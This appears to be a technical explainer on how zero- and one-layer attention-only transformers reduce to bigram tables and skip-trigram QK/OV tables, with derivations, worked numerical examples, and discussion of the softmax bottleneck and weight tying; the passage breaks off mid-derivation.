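# Bigram and skip-trigram statistics in zero- and one-layer attention-only transformers

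## Next-token prediction, attention heads and n-gram statistics

Bigram statistics record how often each word in a body of text directly follows each other word. Skip-trigram statistics record how a word that occurred anywhere earlier changes what tends to follow the current one. Both can be written as tables, which makes them useful for studying transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights what computation it performs, can rewrite the smallest transformers largely as tables of this kind and then look for the same tables in bigger ones.

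### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. It assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", while "of" is unlikely.

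In practice the units are tokens rather than words. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, a piece of a word, a space or a symbol. Most common English words are a single token, often with the preceding space attached. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the twelve German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy become 27 tokens.

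For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(k) = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here u_k is the logit of token k. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to any other token's by e, about 2.7. Interpretability researchers prefer to work with logits because contributions to a logit add up. If several parts of a network each add something to the logit for "food", researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

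The error in training is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Heintz (2026), in a lecture at Linköping University, derives the loss from the idea that a good model assigns high probability to its training data. The probability of the data is a product of many numbers no greater than 1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise.

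### Bigrams, trigrams and skip-trigrams

An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words or tokens, so "the water" is a bigram and "the water of" is a trigram. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it and ignores everything earlier. For a bigram model that leaves the current token alone. The simplest way to estimate its probabilities is to count how often token b follows token a, and to divide by the number of times a occurs:

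P(b | a) = C(ab) / C(a)

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example using 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The table below is part of theirs. Each row is a current word, each column is a next word, and each cell gives the count followed by the probability.

| Current word (occurrences) | want | to | eat | chinese | food |
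|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i (2,533) | 827 → 0.33 | 0 | 9 → 0.0036 | 0 | 0 |
| want (927) | 0 | 608 → 0.66 | 1 → 0.0011 | 6 → 0.0065 | 6 → 0.0065 |
| to (2,417) | 0 | 4 → 0.0017 | 686 → 0.28 | 2 → 0.00083 | 0 |
| eat (746) | 0 | 2 → 0.0027 | 0 | 16 → 0.021 | 2 → 0.0027 |
| chinese (158) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 → 0.52 |

Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For "i want english food", with markers for the start and end of the sentence, the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031. The loss is the average of the factors' negative logarithms, about 2.1. The rare step from "want" to "english" accounts for roughly two thirds of it.

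A bigram table filled in with the relative frequencies from a text gives that text the highest probability of any bigram table, and therefore the lowest cross-entropy loss. A neural network that receives only the current token reaches its lowest possible loss on its training data when its predictions match the relative frequencies in that data.

A bigram table leaves out everything before the current word. "Food" has a probability of 0.52 after "chinese" whatever the speaker said at the start of the sentence. Longer n-grams include more context, but their tables grow very fast. The restaurant corpus has a vocabulary of 1,446 words, which allows about 2.1 million bigrams and 3 billion trigrams, and almost none of those trigrams occur in it.

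*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses "skip-trigram" for patterns of the form "A … B C", adapting the term from the "skip-gram" of earlier work on word embeddings. B is the current token, C is a candidate for the next token, and A is a token that occurred anywhere earlier. A skip-trigram can therefore use distant context, though it ignores most of it. Suppose "piano" occurred two sentences ago and the current word is "the". A bigram table gives "keys" the same low probability as after any other "the", but an entry for "piano … the keys" raises it. An ordinary trigram could not do this, because it covers only the two words directly before the next one. In this usage, a skip-trigram makes C more or less likely, on top of what the bigram table contributes. A, B and C are also called the source, destination and output tokens because of how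 attention works.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. The embedding matrix W_E first turns each token into a vector of d numbers (512 in the original transformer). Each layer then computes an output for every position from these vectors and adds it to the vector at that position. Elhage and colleagues call the running total, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into one logit per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

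Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and only this kind of layer moves information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, for instance by replacing negative ones with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to width d. A standard transformer alternates the two kinds, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such pairs. Real models also rescale the vectors before each layer (layer normalisation) and represent each token's position in the text, which complicates the equations much more than it changes this outline.

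### One attention head, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the computation inside a single head in an earlier draft of their textbook. Here, x_i is the vector at position i.

1. From the vector at each position the head computes three shorter ones: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. In the original transformer each had 64 numbers.
2. To produce its output at position i, the head compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their length: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k. The division keeps scores from growing so large that they disrupt training.
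3. A softmax over these scores gives the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1. Positions after i get a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero. Otherwise the model could use the very token it has to predict.
4. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. The output matrix W_O brings r_i back to width d, and the head adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

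Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the first, second and third tokens. As in the softmax example above, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head's output at position three consists mostly of what W_V extracted from the first token. Researchers say that the third token attends to the first. Because the weights sum to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

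Textbooks usually stack the results r of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …. Heads in the same layer therefore make separate contributions to the residual stream, and researchers can study each head separately.

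Within each head, W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and what it adds to the residual stream. Combining each pair of matrices with the embedding and unembedding gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table describes where the head attends, and the OV table describes how attending there affects the next-token prediction.

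### Why researchers removed the MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper in December 2021. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Their motive was safety. Developers and users often discover abilities and faults in large models, sometimes years after training, and a readable account of the computation might help people explain such problems or even find them in advance. The Distill Circuits thread had tried the same with vision networks, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable effort for transformers. They decided to start with the simplest possible models and work upwards.

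Most numbers inside a transformer mean nothing on their own. Rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, and the matrices to match, gives a model with exactly the same outputs, so no single entry of such a vector has a fixed interpretation. Tokens do have a fixed interpretation, so multiplying out a chain of matrices that starts and ends at a token gives a table in which every entry relates particular tokens. The shortest such chain is W_U W_E, the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Each of its entries is the amount by which one current token raises or lowers the logit of one possible next token.

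MLP layers prevent a transformer from being expanded into a sum of token-to-token terms, because the nonlinear function between their two matrices means the matrices can't be multiplied together. Attention also has a nonlinearity, the softmax, but it affects only the weights A_ij. With those held fixed, everything else a head does is linear. Elhage and colleagues could therefore expand their models in this way once they removed the MLP layers. They also say they left these layers out because they had had much less success in understanding them.

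Attention-only models leave out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with those layers, so less than the remaining third can be understood without them. Elhage and colleagues call the omission a major weakness of their work. They treat their other simplifications as superficial. They leave out bias terms, which a slightly larger model can absorb into its weights, and they fold layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices, up to a scaling factor that varies from position to position.

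The resulting models had zero, one or two attention layers, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so d is 768. They read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A single token-to-token table for such a model has about 2.5 billion entries, so even a complete translation of the model into tables would be far too large for a person to read through. In two-layer models, heads can also build on the output of other heads, and the models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it there.

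### Two claims and the evidence for them

The 2021 paper claims that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can at best reproduce bigram statistics. It also claims that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers amounts to a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models. The attention heads supply the skip-trigram models by attending from the current token B to an earlier token A and using information from A to adjust the logit of a possible next token C.

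The zero-layer claim leaves little to dispute, because such a model cannot carry information between positions. The remaining question is how closely a table that has to pass through d numbers per token can match the real bigram statistics. The one-layer claim is harder to judge because it combines a rewriting of equations with an interpretation of the result. A skip-trigram involves one earlier token, but an attention weight depends on all of them through the softmax, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The main dispute is whether this is a technicality or a serious flaw in the skip-trigram reading.

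Algebra can establish the exact form of the bigram and skip-trigram tables, but researchers have to inspect the weights of trained models to find the values, and they risk picking a few striking entries out of billions. Proofs can show that one attention layer computes some functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can, and that it cannot compute others without a great many heads. Researchers can also train models on artificial tasks with known answers to check whether they actually learn the solutions that the mathematics permits.

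*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that trained language models contain very small subsets of parameters that are enough for basic next-token predictions, and that removing these subsets drastically hurts performance. This is good evidence that bigram statistics still play a role in deep transformers with MLP layers, the kind people use. It doesn't show whether skip-trigrams do too.

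## The exact algebra of a transformer with no layers

A zero-layer transformer predicts the next token from the current token alone, so a table with one logit for each pair of current and next tokens fully describes it. We can derive the table with the lowest loss algebraically. A real model can usually store only an approximation of this table, because it computes each row from a vector of d numbers.

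### From two matrices to one table

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let t_a be a list of V zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to token a. The embedding matrix W_E has d rows and V columns, and multiplying it by t_a picks out column a, the embedding e_a. The unembedding matrix W_U has V rows and d columns. Its row u_b belongs to the possible next token b. The logits after token a are

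W_U (W_E t_a) = (W_U W_E) t_a = T t_a

Nothing nonlinear comes between the two matrices, so they collapse into one V-by-V table, T = W_U W_E. Each entry is a dot product:

T(a→b) = u_b · e_a

The predictions depend only on T. For any invertible d-by-d matrix R, the pair W_U R⁻¹ and R W_E gives the same table T as W_U and W_E. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes the same freedom in word embeddings. If two separate matrices factorise a table of word statistics, the statistics fix the word vectors only up to an arbitrary linear transformation. The distance between two embeddings in a zero-layer model therefore has no meaning by itself.

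### The table with the lowest loss

Suppose the training text contains N pairs of adjacent tokens. Then the average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_{a,b} C(ab) log p(b | a)

Here C(ab) is the bigram count, as before, and p(b | a) is the model's probability for b after a, as opposed to the relative frequency P(b | a) in the text. Let f(a) = C(a)/N be the share of pairs that begin with a. Adding and subtracting log P(b | a) splits the loss in two:

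L = Σ_a f(a) H(a) + Σ_a f(a) KL(a)

H(a) = −Σ_b P(b | a) log P(b | a)

KL(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) log [P(b | a) / p(b | a)]

H(a) is the entropy of the next token after a. It depends only on the text, so no choice of weights can change it. KL(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the one in the text. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training a zero-layer model therefore means minimising the sum of these divergences over all current tokens, each weighted by the token's frequency. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write the loss of any language model in an equivalent way, using a matrix of counts with a row for each distinct context. In a zero-layer model, the contexts are the V possible current tokens.

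The sum reaches its minimum when softmax turns each row of logits into the relative frequencies, which happens exactly when

T(a→b) = log P(b | a) + c_a

The constant c_a can be any number, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. In the restaurant corpus, "want" follows "i" 827 times and "eat" follows it 9 times. After "i", the best table therefore gives "want" a logit that is log(827/9), or about 4.5, higher than that of "eat". Elhage and colleagues summarize this result by saying that the optimal W_U W_E approximates the bigram log-likelihood.

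### Pairs that never occur

The formula fails for pairs that are missing from the text. Their relative frequency is zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no product of two matrices with finite entries contains minus infinity. Most possible pairs are missing. A text of a billion tokens contains fewer than a billion distinct pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion.

Training pushes the logits of missing pairs down for as long as it continues. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, calculated how fast this happens in a simple case, where k of the V tokens are equally likely to come next and the others never do. They treated gradient descent as a continuous process running for a time t. Late in training, the divergence is about

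KL ≈ k(V − k) / (V t)

Doubling the training time halves the remaining error, so the error never reaches zero. At any given time, the error is larger when more continuations are possible. This part of the analysis lets the logits vary freely, so the width d does not cause the slow convergence.

A small positive probability for a pair missing from the training text is often useful, since the pair may well appear in another text. It counts as an error only when measured against the training text.

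### Squeezing the table through d numbers

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and d = 768, each of the two matrices has 38.4 million entries. Together they have about 77 million, or 3% of the 2.5 billion in the full table. For any current token, the 50,000 logits are a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of W_U, with the token's embedding as the weights, so T has rank at most 768.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out what this means for language models in general. They arranged the true log-probabilities in a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each next token. A model of width d can match this matrix exactly only if adding some constant to each row can bring the matrix's rank to d or less. These constants can change the rank by at most one. The authors assumed that every next token has a probability above zero, so that the log-probabilities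 are finite, and that the network before the unembedding can produce any vector for any context. The second assumption is an idealisation for a deep network, but it is literally true of a zero-layer model, where each current token has its own embedding.

When an exact fit is impossible, the loss determines which errors the model makes. Suppose each logit differs from its ideal value by a small amount δ(a→b), and let δ̄_a be the average of these errors after token a, weighted by P(b | a). Expanding the divergence to second order gives

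excess loss ≈ ½ Σ_{a,b} (C(ab)/N) (δ(a→b) − δ̄_a)²

This is a squared error that weights each pair by its frequency. A low-rank fit therefore keeps the common pairs and the patterns that many tokens share. For example, thousands of adjectives tend to precede nouns, and a few shared dimensions can capture much of that pattern. Fitting a rare token with an unusual successor uses capacity that would lower the loss more elsewhere. The approximation holds only for small errors, so it doesn't cover pairs that never occur. Those pairs raise the loss by taking probability away from pairs that do occur.

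Compression also helps a model generalise. Yang and colleagues point out that an n-gram table has no rank limit but generalises poorly because it has so many free entries. A low-rank model has to build every row from shared patterns, so it can make reasonable predictions for pairs that never appeared in training.

### The same factorisation in word embeddings

Researchers had already found this kind of compression in word embeddings. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed the skip-gram method behind the word2vec software. It trains one vector for each word and another for each context word. It raises the dot product for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for k randomly drawn pairs per observed one. Levy and Goldberg set the derivative of the objective to zero and found that, given enough dimensions, the best dot product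 is

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. For a current token a and a next token b, it equals log P(b | a) − log P(b), which differs from the bigram log-likelihood only by a term for how common b is overall. A related method, noise-contrastive estimation, is even closer to the zero-layer case because it factorises log conditional probabilities shifted by log k. But neither method is a next-token predictor. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used the two words on each side as contexts, so the table recorded which words occur near each other but not their order.

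Those experiments also show how much the width and the weighting matter. The corpus was English Wikipedia, with 1.5 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 189,533. With one random pair per observed pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. Levy and Goldberg also tried singular value decomposition, the standard way to find the best low-rank approximation when every cell counts equally, on a version of the table with its negative entries set to zero. Its error fell only from 26.1% to 24.2% over the same range. They note that this method ignores how often each pair occurs and performs poorly on the many pairs that never occur.

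### Four tokens on a circle

A very small width can still go a long way. Take a language with four tokens that always follow one another in the cycle A, B, C, D, A and so on, and a model with d = 2. Place the four unembedding vectors on a circle of radius 1, a quarter-turn apart:

u_A = (1, 0), u_B = (0, 1), u_C = (−1, 0), u_D = (0, −1)

Let each token's embedding point towards the unembedding of its successor, with length s. Then e_A = s·u_B, e_B = s·u_C, and so on. The dot products give this table, with current tokens in rows and next tokens in columns:

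| Current token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | s | 0 | −s |
| B | −s | 0 | s | 0 |
| C | 0 | −s | 0 | s |
| D | s | 0 | −s | 0 |

The correct successor has the highest logit in every row. Its probability is e^s / (e^s + 2 + e^(−s)), which is 0.53 for s = 1, 0.91 for s = 3 and 0.99 for s = 5. Increasing s brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, although the ideal table contains twelve entries of minus infinity.

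Godey and Artzi use the same construction to prove that, with d = 2 and a vocabulary of any size, a model can pick the most likely next token after every context and give it the right probability to any precision. They place all the tokens on a circle and point each context's vector at its most likely next token. As the vector's length grows from zero to infinity, that token's probability rises from 1/V to 1, so some length gives the right value.

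The other probabilities are harder to control. Suppose the cycle is noisy, so that the expected token comes next 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The table below compares how often each token follows A in the text with the model's predictions.

| After A | B | C | D | A | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the text | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| d = 2, s = 1.63 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
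| d = 2, s = 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.060 |
| d = 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Setting s to 1.63 gives B the correct 70%, but D gets too little probability because it is on the opposite side of the circle from B. The lowest loss for this arrangement is at s = 1.39, where the model underestimates B but has a smaller error on D. With a third dimension, the four tokens can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. All the wrong answers are then equally far from the right one, and the fit is exact. In general, V − 1 dimensions are enough for any table without zeros, and some tables need that many.

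The circle also becomes impractical as the vocabulary grows. With 50,000 tokens on it, neighbours are so close together that the embeddings would have to be about 600 million times as long as the unembeddings for the top logit to exceed the next by 5.

### How much the rank limit matters in practice

Real models are much wider than 2, and several recent results suggest that the softmax bottleneck limits them less than its name implies. Zucchet and colleagues generalise the circle to higher dimensions. To represent every possible set of k equally likely next tokens, a model needs a width of at least 2k, so d = 768 is enough for any choice of up to 384 tokens. This assumes ideal vectors, and allowing for small errors in them raises the required width by a factor that grows with log(V/k). *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026)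 proves that even a random unembedding lets a model set the probabilities of a fairly large number of top tokens accurately. The bottleneck is therefore most likely to affect a zero-layer model's predictions after tokens like "the" or a comma, which thousands of different tokens can follow.

A narrow output layer can also prevent some tokens from ever having the highest logit. If a fifth token sat at the centre of the circle, its logit would always be 0, and for any nonzero embedding some token on the circle would have a higher one. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez looked for such tokens in 150 trained models and found them in 13.

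Whether natural language needs a high rank is still unsettled. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that it does, but admitted that a rigorous proof would be difficult because nobody has access to the true distribution. They replaced the single softmax in a recurrent network with a weighted average of several, which removes the rank limit, and the network's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the Penn Treebank corpus fell from 57.3 to 54.4. This evidence is indirect, because the change could have helped for reasons other than rank.

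Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the rank more directly. They counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several corpora and tested how well a matrix of lower rank could approximate the resulting probabilities. The error fell by half with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions but became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. These numbers probably overstate the problem for a zero-layer model, because the experiment used contexts of four tokens instead of one, weighted all contexts equally, and approximated probabilities, whereas the rank limit applies to their logarithms. They also trained new output layers of restricted rank on top of existing models. Performance suffered noticeably only below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. A width of 768 is just under this, while many current models are several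 times wider.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives evidence against Yang's hypothesis. It reports that logits whose rank equals the model's width can fit the next-token frequencies in an evaluation sample well. It leaves open whether this would hold for more contexts, which matters because a matrix with one row per context automatically has low rank when there are few contexts.

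A table that fits into d dimensions may still be hard to learn. Godey and Artzi showed this with an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. The bigram table is simple, since each symbol follows itself, and they proved that two dimensions are enough to represent it. They trained transformers of width 576 on this language with different vocabulary sizes, each on 41 million tokens. With 16,384 symbols, the model's samples repeated the starting symbol correctly. With 32,768, the samples began to drift, and with 131,072, the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. Each symbol appeared less often when the vocabulary was larger, but even in the largest vocabulary it appeared about 300 times.

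Godey and Artzi blame the gradient. If training could adjust T directly, the slope of the loss for each entry would be

∂L/∂T(a→b) = f(a) [p(b | a) − P(b | a)]

These slopes form a matrix whose rank can be close to V. But a gradient step on two matrices of width d changes T by a matrix of rank at most 2d (ignoring a term that is negligible for small steps), so much of the correction is lost. The effect also appeared in ordinary training. Among models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, the rank-4,096 model needed fewer than 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion.

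### The direct path in larger models

The term W_U W_E appears in the equations of every transformer because the residual stream carries the original embedding to the unembedding. In transformers with layers, this term can still express only bigram statistics, but attention heads can also contribute to them by attending to the current token, and MLP layers by processing it. Both change the logits in ways that depend on that token. Chang and Bergen (2025) report that the bigram subnetworks of trained models are concentrated in the first MLP layer.

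Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path in larger models as a kind of "residual" that covers the bigram statistics the rest of the model leaves out. If training could set the entries of T freely while the rest of the model stayed fixed, the gradient with respect to T would be zero, and the loss lowest, when the whole model's predictions, averaged over all occurrences of a, matched the frequencies P(b | a). The direct path would then have to make up the difference between those frequencies and what the other parts already predict. Elhage and colleagues observe that it often seems to hold pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Reading W_U W_E from a deep model as its bigram table is therefore misleading, because a very common pair can have a small entry when other layers handle it.

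### Why the unembedding does not undo the embedding

The embedding e_a has to encode what tends to come after a, and the unembedding u_a has to encode what tends to come before it. Despite the name "unembedding", W_U therefore doesn't reverse W_E. If it did, T would have large entries on its diagonal, and the model would predict that every token repeats itself, which is rare in text.

Measurements on trained models are consistent with this. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal in models that keep two separate matrices. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two matrices of a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction. It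 rose to 0.44 after the best rotation of one set of vectors and to 0.57 after the best linear map. Orthogonality alone is weak evidence of separate roles, because random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, but it does rule out one matrix simply reversing the other.

### One matrix for both jobs

Many models nevertheless use a single matrix for both purposes, setting W_U equal to the transpose of W_E. This practice, called weight tying, saves a large share of the parameters in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two matrices make up 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, but only 9% in Pythia 2.8B. GPT-2 and Gemma use weight tying, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters use it, and those with 8 billion or more do not.

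With tied embeddings, the direct path becomes

T(a→b) = e_b · e_a = T(b→a)

Weight tying makes the table of bigram logits symmetric, so raising the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" raises that of "Barack" after "Obama" by the same amount. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives this as a reason against weight tying, with the example that "The" often follows a full stop but a full stop rarely follows "The".

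A tied zero-layer model cannot even learn the four-token cycle, however large d is. Getting every prediction right would require

T(A→B) > T(A→D), T(B→C) > T(B→A), T(C→D) > T(C→B), T(D→A) > T(D→C)

In a symmetric table, the four left-hand sides have the same sum as the four right-hand sides, so the inequalities cannot all hold. Giving each output token its own bias doesn't help, since the biases cancel when the two sums are compared. The table for the cycle shown earlier is antisymmetric, with T(A→B) = s and T(B→A) = −s.

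A long text sampled from a tied model would contain "of the" and "the of" equally often, even though p(b | a) and p(a | b) can differ. They can differ because softmax divides each row by its own total, Z_a = Σ_b exp T(a→b). But each token a occurs in the text in proportion to Z_a, so the pair "ab" occurs in proportion to exp T(a→b), which equals exp T(b→a). The token with the longest embedding would also be its own most likely successor, since no other embedding can have a larger dot product with it.

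In a tied model, W_U W_E cannot hold a one-way pair such as "Barack Obama" without its reverse. Deeper models can still learn the order because their attention and MLP layers can treat the two orders differently. According to Nanda's glossary, tying makes no significant difference to performance, but Lopardo and colleagues argue that it can do harm at scale. They found that the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B resembles the unembedding of the untied version (average similarity 0.72 after the best linear map) more than its embedding (0.53). The output layer's gradients are larger early in training and shape the matrix for predicting tokens, so the first layers have to work with embeddings that suit them less well.

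## The exact algebra of one attention layer

A transformer with one attention layer still contains the table W_U W_E, and each head adds a QK table and an OV table of the same size. If we ignore complications such as layer normalisation and position, these tables and the softmax reproduce the model's output exactly.

### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Let t_i be the one-hot vector of the token at position i, so that the embedding there is x_i = W_E t_i. The attention layer adds the output of every head:

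y_i = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j

The superscript h labels the head, and j runs over all positions up to and including i. With W_OV^h as shorthand for W_O^h W_V^h, multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

W_U y_i = (W_U W_E) t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The first term is the direct path. Each of the others follows one route from a token, through a single head, to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. A model with 12 heads has 13 such terms. For all positions at once, they write the sum as

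Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The symbol ⊗ pairs a matrix that mixes positions with a matrix that acts on the vector at each position. In the direct path, the position-mixing matrix is the identity matrix Id, so nothing moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same algebraic structure earlier.

The attention weights come from another chain of matrices. The score between two positions is the dot product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j, so with W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h the weights are

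A^h = softmax(t^T W_E^T W_QK^h W_E t)

Here t is the matrix whose columns are t_1, t_2 and so on, and the softmax runs over the source positions separately for each destination position. W_Q already includes the usual scaling factor of 1/√d_k.

### The QK and OV tables

Both chains begin and end at tokens, so each multiplies out to a V-by-V table:

QK^h = W_E^T W_QK^h W_E

OV^h = W_U W_OV^h W_E

The entry QK^h(b, a) is the attention score from destination token b to source token a. If one entry in a row is higher than another by 1, the head attends e times as much to the first token as to the second when both are in the context. OV^h(a→c) is the amount the head would add to the logit of c if all its attention were on a. If half its attention is on a, the contribution from a is half as large.

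For a context a_1, …, a_n that ends in the current token b, the logit of a possible next token c is

u(c) = T(b→c) + Σ_h Σ_j [exp QK^h(b, a_j) / Z^h] OV^h(a_j→c)

Z^h = Σ_k exp QK^h(b, a_k)

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) writes a model with one head and no position information in the same way, as three vocabulary tables. The formula is exact. A model with 12 heads needs 25 tables, which have 62.5 billion entries in total for a vocabulary of 50,000, although the model has only about 79 million parameters.

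The individual matrices inside a head affect its output only through their products. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that for any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q by S W_Q and W_K by S^(−T) W_K leaves every attention score unchanged, and that a similar change to W_O and W_V leaves the head's output unchanged. Queries, keys and values therefore have no fixed interpretation of their own, just as embeddings have none in a zero-layer model. For 12 heads of width 64, Morrow's count implies that about 4% of the attention layer's parameters are redundant in this way.

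### A worked example with five tokens

The example model has one head, no position information, and a vocabulary of "the", "piano", "door", "keys" and "handle". The numbers are made up, but ten dimensions are enough to produce any tables of this size, because five can hold the current token while the head writes to the other five.

The QK table has a row for each destination token and a column for each source token:

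| Destination | the | piano | door | keys | handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| piano, door or handle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OV table has a row for each source token and a column for each output token:

| Source | the | piano | door | keys | handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| piano | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| door | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
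| keys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| handle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the context is "the piano the". The current token is the second "the", so the scores for the three positions are 0, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, with a sum of 9.39, which gives attention weights of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. The OV row for "the" contains only zeros, so the head's output is 0.787 times the row for "piano". It adds 1.57 to the logit of "piano" and 3.15 to that of "keys". The direct path supplies the bigram logits after "the":

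| Next token | Direct path | Head | Logit | Probability | Probability without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| piano | 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| keys | 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| handle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The head raises the probability of "keys" from 0.13 to 0.58. The probability of "piano" falls slightly even though its logit rises, because the logit of "keys" rises more.

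### A skip-trigram is a pair of entries

The skip-trigram "piano … the keys" corresponds to two numbers in these tables. QK(the, piano) = 2 makes "the" attend to an earlier "piano", and OV(piano→keys) = 4 makes an attended "piano" raise the logit of "keys". Both have to be large for the skip-trigram to have much effect, because the OV entry is multiplied by the attention weight, which the QK score helps determine.

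No entry in either table involves all three tokens. The numerator of a head's contribution is exp QK(b, a) × OV(a→c), which has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

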